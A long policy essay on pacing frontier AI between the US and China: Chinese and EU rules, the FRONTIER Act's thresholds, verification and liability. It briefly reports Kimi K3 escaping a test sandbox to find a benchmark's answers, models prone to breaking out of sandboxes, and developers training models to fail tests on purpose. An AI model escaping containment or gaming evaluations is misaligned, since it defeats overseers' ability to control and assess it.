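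One counterargument is that Chinese developers can innovate on their own. *America First* describes them as extremely talented teams that stay within months of the frontier with less money and computing capacity. A comparison with Amazon supports this. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the best American open-weight model, but Raschka placed it 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips and faces no export controls, so it should have beaten Moonshot if chips were all that mattered.

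However, the comparison doesn't show how much Moonshot copied. Moonshot might have better researchers, or it might have distilled American models more aggressively than Amazon was willing or legally able to. The longer lag on private tests doesn't show this either, because a model may do worse on unfamiliar questions if it learned from another model's answers or if its developers trained it too closely on public tests.

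Chinese developers could also do more research themselves if they could copy less. If that research replaced all the lost copying at the same speed, the American slowdown would again erase a six-month lead in five years instead of ten. But then they would have had little reason to copy, unless copying was cheaper. With limited chips, they would probably have to give up some other research to replace what they had copied. That would slow them down, though by less than the example with half of the copying blocked assumes.

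## Whether foreign rivals are bound by rules too

A Chinese company must satisfy a regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public, which no American federal statute requires. Estimates of how much a slowdown would harm the United States usually assume, wrongly, that Chinese developers face no safeguards. But most Chinese rules exist to control information and do little to prevent the catastrophes that American security bills address.

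### What China requires before release

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can hold up a registration until it is satisfied, so registration works much like licensing. The process is not prohibitive, since 346 services had completed it by the end of March 2025.

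In February 2024, a government standards committee issued a technical document explaining how to do the assessment. The developer samples its training data and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

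The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No group covers help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's hidden data. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control was a central goal of China's three most important AI regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

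A model can satisfy rules like these and still help a hacker. Moonshot, a Beijing company, has to follow the rules because it offers its Kimi models to the public in China. Yet NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when American and British government testers told Kimi K3 to write exploits and attack a simulated corporate network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

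Complying with content rules takes Chinese developers time and money, so the rules affect the competition whatever their purpose. But they apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they work more like a hold on release than a limit on research. A laboratory can train a stronger model, use it for research and sell it abroad without passing the required tests.

Beijing has begun to address other dangers, mostly in general terms. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that a new article of the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen risk prevention and security supervision for AI but sets no detailed duties. In April 2026, ten government agencies issued trial rules on the ethics of AI research that rely mainly on institutions reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.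 Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees those rules and newer ones on AI agents and human-like chatbots as a move from broad principles to detailed requirements.

Like the United States, China has no national law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from AI. A Chinese government framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies are not required to follow it. China's legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft.

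### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI safe and controllable, and warned that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating such code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

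According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the restrictions would cover other large models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Most American laws use the same compute threshold, but they require developers above it to manage the dangers of their models, whereas a Chinese developer would need permission to transfer the technology to foreigners.

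Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Beijing is concerned with who owns and runs the technology. Rong traces the controls partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

The draft's treatment of open-source models removes much of its value as a safeguard. It exempts technology that developers have already published and would give new open-source releases automatic licences, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects their open versions to escape the restrictions. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that is also above that size, would be restricted. A developer could therefore more easily give a model to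 everyone, including criminals, than license it to a single foreign company. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was made available for download at about the time of the proposal.

Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. A social media account linked to Chinese state television said AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

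Beijing is nevertheless willing to restrict its own companies when it sees a national interest in doing so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, industry participants warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and hurt Chinese companies abroad. American developers tell Congress much the same thing. But restricting foreign access to a model does not slow its development at home, so such limits are poor evidence that China would accept a limit on capability.

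### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provides better evidence of restraint. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes the company as aiming to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

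Moonshot measured the effect by having several models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

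The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they erased only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test without the cuts, but now ranks slightly below it.

Moonshot gave up performance that some customers would have valued, apparently without any law requiring it to. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a model launch, though it appeared in a launch post, not a technical report. The company also had reasons to want a better reputation. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had escaped a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online. China had proposed its controls on cyber tools only a week before the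 launch.

A follower can meet Moonshot's stated aim more easily than a leader can, because the aim allows the company to match whatever others have already released. The aim does not bind DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Moonshot could drop it for its next model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can also train the model further on hacking material. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

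### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act binds any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore have the same basic duties there as Mistral, a French developer, and the same extra duties if a model poses systemic risk. Developers from outside the EU must generally also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators.

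These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began only in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, and it exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than a typical start-up needs for fine-tuning.

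Much of the easing in Europe concerns other parts of the act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices would get until August 2028. The Commission also proposed extending some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It did not propose postponing the basic duties on general-purpose models.

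European rules give neither country's developers an advantage in Europe, as long as the Commission enforces them equally. The rules have less influence on the race between the two countries, since a laboratory can avoid them by not offering its newest model in Europe.

### How a national rule reaches foreign developers

A government that controls access to a valuable market can make foreign companies follow its rules. Congress could require every model sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, to pass the same tests. American developers would then not lose customers at home to untested Chinese models, though they could still lose customers in countries without such a rule.

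Restricting market access is a less effective way to enforce rules on foreign developers when their models' weights are open. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run the model themselves. A developer that earns little from a country also has little financial reason to comply with its regulators.

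Government purchasing rules can affect models built into other companies' products. The coding start-up Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work, according to Fortune (2026). If federal agencies bought only software built on evaluated models, a supplier in Cursor's position would have to get Kimi evaluated or replace it. Moonshot might then want to cooperate, but the immediate burden would fall on an American start-up that had chosen a cheap model.

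Governments could also enforce a rule through cloud companies, because the largest open models are too big for most users' own computers. Storing 3 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 1.5 terabytes, which would fill about 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most businesses would rent that hardware. A rule for cloud companies could therefore keep an untested model from most customers, but not from a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips. Users can also distill a large open model into a smaller one that needs far less hardware.

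Cloud rules could also cover model training. Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centres, and a government could require the owners to report large training runs, much as the four senators proposed in 2024. Developers could respond by switching to Chinese chips or renting from owners outside American control.

According to Trivium China, Beijing is moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad, while Washington limits their spread into the United States. Neither restriction would stop a Chinese laboratory from training a more capable model for its own use.

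### The prospects for a mutual limit

Only an agreement with China could limit that kind of development directly. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 40 percent chance of overtaking the United States if the race continues, and no chance if both countries slow down equally. They would agree to slow down only if they valued the added safety more than that 40 percent chance. If American pressure reduced the chance to 10 percent, they would give up much less by agreeing.

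Chip exports are the most obvious thing for Washington to restrict, but the threat helps in bargaining only if the United States would ease the pressure in return for a deal. Many people who prioritize the American lead want strict chip controls to be permanent, and Bessent kept those controls out of his September talks with Chinese officials. China might also respond by building up its own chip industry faster, which would weaken the threat over time.

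The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before President Xi's visit to the United States, also cautioned in its full title against ruling the two leaders out. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. After the visit, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin discussions on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

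AsiaOne reports that the two countries also set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, although the details of Bessent's alert system were probably still unsettled in early October. They had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments limits how capable a model either country may build.

Chinese officials have treated American calls for a slowdown as a tactic. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned fear-mongering and confrontation, and Beijing linked the calls to a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's September essay gave them some grounds for suspicion. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and combined his plan for pacing with demands for tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

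Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, called warnings of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, blamed American zero-sum thinking but said no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that major economies needed to coordinate. Qi writes for a state newspaper, so these remarks are better evidence of what Beijing wants to say publicly than of what it would accept in private.

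China also has reasons to fear advanced AI. According to AsiaOne, Beijing worried about how a model like Anthropic's Mythos could be used in a cyberattack. The same worry led Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

### Checking that the other side complies

John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. Neither government is likely to trust the other's promise to do so. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. If the two countries can't agree about what a well-known company is doing, they will find it harder to trust each other about secret projects.

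Training a model leaves few distinctive traces outside the data centre. A four-month run of 10^26 operations would need 10,000 chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 15 megawatts, a tiny fraction of the generating capacity that China adds each year. A satellite image would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Better training methods make detection even harder. If Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual fall in training costs is right, a run that needs 10,000 chips now would need only 2,500 a year later.

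Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a technical way to check whether countries follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory so that nobody could train a large model on undeclared ones. This tracking is easier because few companies can make such chips. But the plan requires tamper-resistant hardware and an account of the chips already in use, and both countries would have to risk exposing some of their most valuable secrets to inspectors.

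Verification doesn't have to catch every violation if it catches large ones soon enough. A country that secretly developed AI 10 percent faster than agreed would gain 0.6 months in half a year. Going 50 percent faster would gain it three months, but it would need many more chips and researchers, and someone would be more likely to notice or talk. A gain of 0.6 months might be tolerable to a country with a six-month lead. The same gain would be much more dangerous if AI had begun to do most AI research.

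The two governments could begin with promises that are easier to check, such as keeping dangerous abilities out of open-weight releases. American and British officials needed no inspectors in Beijing to find that Kimi K3's safeguards failed, and anyone with enough hardware can now test whether Moonshot's cuts to K3's successor worked. Open weights make a model easier to inspect, though they also make it harder to control. Such tests would still miss any model that a laboratory kept for its own research.

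## Which developers the rules should cover

American lawmakers can decide which of their own developers to regulate even if China never accepts a mutual limit. Most have compromised by placing strict duties on the largest developers and light duties or none on the rest. Representative Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

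In principle, the compromise serves all three aims. The companies most likely to build a dangerous model would have to adopt safeguards, which they could pay for from budgets of billions of dollars, while start-ups would have few obligations. But a law needs thresholds that officials can measure, and a badly chosen one will burden new developers whose models are harmless or fail to cover established companies whose models are dangerous.

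### The thresholds

California's SB 53 requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

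The June 2026 federal draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without having to file even the basic reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped the revenue threshold from the lowest of its three tiers. Companies in a higher tier must also meet all the requirements of the tiers below.

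| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report when releasing a frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and development spending of $1 billion or more, both over 36 months | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration and a fee; reports on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
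| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and development spending of $10 billion or more, both over 36 months | Continuous assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

Revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million threshold. The spending condition does the most to protect small companies, because $1 billion over three years is about $333 million a year. The sponsors defined development spending broadly to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how a company accounts for them. Affiliates' revenue and spending also count, which makes it harder for a company to avoid a tier by splitting itself up.

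The July text was still the only version in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, one co-sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, hoped to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. That change did not concern the tiers. The bill now before Congress is a revised version. Unlike the July text, it would not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. The revision may also have changed the tiers, so what follows applies to the July text.

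### Five invented developers

This table sorts some imaginary companies into the tiers to show how the thresholds work together. The second, third and fourth companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Tier | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations | None | Nothing |
| Laboratory with no revenue and $12 billion in spending | Frontier developer | Report incidents; publish a transparency report if it releases a model |
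| Laboratory with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending | Large | Also adopt a framework, hire an auditor and register |
| Company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in spending | Very large | Also retain an IVO |
| Large company whose newest model took fewer than 10^26 operations | Depends on its earlier models | Nothing specific to the newest model |

The start-up has no federal duties, although its model would be well above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 operations. The American bill adds the computation used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so the start-up could use another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve the model before the bill covered it.

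The laboratory with $200 million in revenue would be exempt from California's framework requirement even if it earned all of it in one year. The federal bill would require both a framework and an audit. If these cost $5 million a year, the laboratory would spend $15 million on them over three years. That is 0.75 percent of its development spending, a tolerable burden for a company of this size.

The classification gives odd results for the laboratory with no revenue and for the large company with an efficient new model.

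### Revenue and spending together

A laboratory that has spent $12 billion is in the lowest tier because it has sold nothing. It might also face fewer requirements than the other companies in that tier. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a laboratory that keeps its models for its own research would not have to publish one. The bill requires reports on the risks of internal use, but only from large developers. So a laboratory that used a powerful model to build a stronger one, and never sold either, would have to tell the government only about incidents.

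Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation noticed this gap and proposed that a developer count as very large if it meets either the revenue or the spending condition. This would put the $12 billion laboratory in the top tier, but it could also cover companies that hardly develop AI. For example, a retailer with $6 billion in revenue over three years would need an IVO under King's rule if it spent $100 million to train one model just above 10^26 operations. That is only one percent of the $10 billion in spending that the bill now requires.

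A test based on spending alone would avoid this problem. The laboratory would be classed as very large, and the retailer would be in the lowest tier. A new company could also start selling its products without worrying that the revenue would bring new duties. The main objection is that a laboratory with no income would have to pay for an IVO, but a laboratory that can raise $12 billion can afford one.

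### A compute line that can only rise

The July text lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to do so.

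If Amodei's guess that training costs fall fourfold each year also holds for the number of operations, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 2.5 × 10^25 in a year. By the first compulsory review, it could take about 6 × 10^24, one-sixteenth of today's number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, the models below 10^26 operations are not frontier models under SB 53, RAISE or the FRONTIER Act.

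Anthropic would then resemble the fifth company in the table. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a model above the line, so a single earlier model keeps a company covered. An IVO would continue to examine a very large company's general practices. But the safety framework needs to cover only frontier models, and the company must report only incidents that involve them. If its efficient new model broke into another company's servers, the bill might not require a report. A company that had never crossed the line would have no obligations under the bill, whatever its revenue and spending.

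King wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the thresholds can't be lowered, and predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered. If that prediction is right, allowing the office to lower the thresholds would help only if Congress also paid for staff who could judge where to set them.

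Lowering the bill's compute threshold would do small companies little harm, because the expensive duties depend on revenue and spending. A start-up newly above the compute threshold would owe only transparency and incident reports. There is still a reasonable argument for allowing the threshold only to rise. People who fear regulatory capture worry that an agency will gradually extend its rules to smaller companies, and a start-up's investors may want assurance that this can't happen. To address these concerns, Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold but not the financial ones.

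### Testing what a model can do

Another option is to cover models based on their abilities. King suggests that the Commerce Department choose a set of demanding benchmarks that indicate potential for catastrophic harm. A model that scored high enough on any of them would count as a frontier model, even if its developer had used little computing power.

A capability threshold would deal with efficient models and reward developers for removing dangerous abilities. Removing abilities, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could take a model below a capability threshold if the cuts went deep enough, but it would not change whether the model met a compute threshold.

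Newcomers must pay to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. If training costs $100 million per 10^26 operations, the start-up's model cost about $40 million. An outside evaluation, which The Future Society estimates at about €101,000, would add less than half a percent. An automated test at $10,000, the maximum price in O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal, would hardly matter. Uncertainty could be more of a problem, because a developer can plan how many operations to use but learns a model's score only after paying to train it. A €101,000 evaluation would also roughly double the cost for a company that spends $100,000 adapting an open-weight model.

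Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the passing score should stay fixed. Open-weight models reach the results of the best closed ones within months, so a fixed score would soon cover many small developers. China's draft export controls include a relative test, which covers the ten most capable models in the world. A relative test keeps the number of covered models steady, but it would stop covering a model that could still help someone make a biological weapon once ten more capable models existed.

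Tests also give developers a reason to cheat. A company could train its model to fail the test questions while keeping the underlying ability, so officials would need to keep the questions secret and replace them often. A compute threshold is easier to check from a developer's records, though a company could misreport those too.

A two-stage rule would limit the expense. Only models above a lower compute line, such as 10^25 operations, would need a test, and developers would have further duties only if their models did well on it. The start-up whose model used 4 × 10^25 operations would pay for one evaluation. A company that spent $100,000 adapting someone else's model would pay nothing if the law counted only the operations used for the adaptation.

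### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposes basing coverage on the developer. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, whatever the size of its individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many dangers come from how a company works, including how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models, and don't depend on the amount of computation in a single training run.

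Kaplan's figures strengthen this argument. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although training each resulting model may take fewer than 10^26 operations. A training run at that scale cost roughly $100 million in 2023, or one percent of the spending needed to reach the bill's top tier. A company's whole research budget is therefore probably a better sign of its capabilities than one training run.

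A company-based rule would cover the fifth company's new model from the start, and the laboratory with no revenue could not avoid the rule by keeping its models private. Newcomers could also prepare more easily, because spending is easier to predict than a benchmark score. A laboratory that spends $50 million a month can predict that it will reach $1 billion in 20 months, and can hire a compliance officer before then.

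A spending threshold misses cheap but dangerous work. A company that spent $10 million on making an open-weight model better at hacking would fall far below any threshold designed for frontier laboratories. Spending can also be a poor measure of resources. A laboratory that received free computing power from a government or an investor might record much less spending than a rival that paid for the same chips.

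The FRONTIER Act already regulates companies to some extent, since its higher tiers depend on spending. But a company enters those tiers only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties then apply only to such models. Congress could remove both limits for companies above the spending thresholds and keep a compute or capability test for smaller ones. Of the options discussed here, this combination would probably close the most gaps while burdening new companies the least, because smaller companies would owe only basic reports.

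### Companies that modify open-weight models

A start-up that adapts an open-weight model may not be able to tell whether the FRONTIER Act covers it. The bill counts the computing operations used in "the original training run" and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The summary from Lori Trahan's office also adds the two together, but it doesn't explain whether the original run counts if another company carried it out.

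Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 10^23 more to adapt it. If the law counts the total, the start-up has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report when it releases the result. If the law counts only the operations the start-up itself used, they amount to a thousandth of the threshold.

The reports might not cost much, but uncertainty about the rules could be expensive. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A cautious investor might insist on a legal opinion before a company with five employees fine-tunes a model.

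Europe's one-third rule is clearer. It would generally make the start-up take on a developer's duties only if its adaptation used more than 5 × 10^25 operations. Congress could write a similar fraction into the bill.

However, a modification that uses little computing can still be dangerous. Someone can remove a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Criminals who do this will not file transparency reports, so Congress would get more protection by requiring the original developer to assess the danger before publishing the weights. Under the July text, publishing the weights of a previously closed model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report.

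### Duties upstream or downstream

A law can place safety duties on the company that trains a general-purpose model, on the companies that adapt it, or on both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) compared these choices in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a weak rule covering only the companies that adapt the model can make the final product less safe.

The model has two companies, a generalist that builds the general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. If either company declines to take part, both earn nothing.

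In the simplest version, revenue is rβ₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The generalist receives a share δ of the revenue. The companies' profits are:

- generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

Suppose r is 2, both cost constants are 1, and the companies always split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 to safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 1. Each company earns 0.75.

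Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, which is lower than the level it had already reached. The generalist now knows that the specialist must meet this standard even if it receives a model with no safety work. If the generalist does no safety work, it has no costs and receives half of the 1.8 in revenue, so it earns 0.9 instead of 0.75. The specialist also receives 0.9 but spends 0.81 to meet the standard, which leaves it with 0.09. The product is less safe than it was before the rule, and the specialist has lost nearly all its profit.

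| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 for the generalist | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 for the generalist and 2 for the specialist | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When strong standards apply to both companies, both earn more than they would without regulation. Each would benefit if the other did more safety work, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do it unless the law makes that promise credible.

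Laufer and colleagues also worked through an example with one generalist and three specialists, in which products differ in performance as well as safety. A minimum safety level of 1.2 for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. When the regulator also set a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist, this no longer happened. They found that a weak rule can reduce safety in a wide range of cases, as long as the generalist would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit without the rule.

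These results suggest that regulating only the uses of AI may not protect start-ups. Many of the companies that adapt models are small, and in the worked example a rule that covers only them shifts both money and effort in the generalist's favour. A start-up that rents a model also can't correct many of the model's faults. For example, it can't retrain a model that tends to break out of its sandbox, though it can stop a chatbot from discussing weapons.

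The model fits catastrophic risk less well than ordinary product safety because it assumes that customers pay for safety, and most victims of a biological attack would not be customers. If a generalist did no voluntary work on such risks, a weak rule for specialists could not displace any. But frontier developers do some of this work now, partly for their reputations, so a weak rule could still lead them to do less. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly.

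The FRONTIER Act places duties on developers of frontier models and leaves states free to regulate companies that deploy AI. That division would be sensible if the federal duties covered every dangerous model. But the July text would have stopped states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk on developers of any AI model, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer of an efficient frontier model could then have had no specific duties while companies deploying it faced only state rules, an arrangement that can backfire. A version that leaves stronger state laws in place would let states fill the gap.

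### Companies just below a line

A company has a reason to stay below a threshold if crossing it suddenly raises its costs. Many French companies, for example, stay just below 50 employees. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $990 million in development spending over three years is close to the FRONTIER Act's large tier. If a framework and an audit cost it $5 million a year, that would be 1.5 percent of its annual development spending. The laboratory might postpone an experiment to delay that cost for a few months, but it would be unlikely to give up a promising model.

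The compute line gives large companies a stronger reason to limit the compute they use in training. A company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in spending that hasn't yet trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could avoid all three tiers by keeping every training run below that line. Kaplan's figures suggest it might still build a frontier model. Developers that have already crossed the line can't leave the lowest tier this way, but they can keep each new model out of most of the rules.

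The three tiers help a growing laboratory because it takes on the framework and compliance audit at $1 billion in spending and the more demanding IVO only at $10 billion. The bill also gives a company 90 days to comply after it first qualifies as large or very large. That is tight for a newcomer starting from nothing, since internal testing alone would take three months by The Future Society's estimate. However, a laboratory that tracks its spending can start early, because the thresholds cover 36 months and it can usually predict when it will cross them.

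Finding an assessor may be harder. The July text delays the IVO requirement until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. A company that qualifies several years later gets only 90 days, even if every IVO is fully booked. A 30-day delay could bring fines of up to $30 million. Congress could solve this by starting the 90 days only when an IVO is available.

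A longer phase-in would help newcomers most with audits, which take time to arrange and can reasonably wait until a company has a framework for auditors to examine. The case for delaying incident reports or the protection of model weights is much weaker, since a stolen model is as useful to a thief on the day its developer crosses the threshold as it is a year later.

Lawmakers could also make the costs rise gradually with a developer's spending. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover registration costs. If the fee were instead 0.1 percent of development spending above $1 billion, a laboratory that had spent $1.01 billion would pay $10,000 and one that had spent $30 billion would pay $29 million. The government could use the money to pay for a newly covered company's first audit, sparing the company most of the cost of coming under the rules.

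## Who sets and enforces the rules

Coverage thresholds determine which developers have duties, but someone must still judge whether their models are safe and have the power to act if they are not. Lawmakers, officials and companies have proposed giving that job to licensing officials, government testers, judges or private assessors. The proposals differ in whether anyone can stop a dangerous model, how long a safe one must wait, and how easily officials or large companies could use the system against new competitors.

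### A licence before release

The four senators proposed licensing in 2024, and Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring it back. Licensing gives officials the most control over a model's release, but it does little about a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

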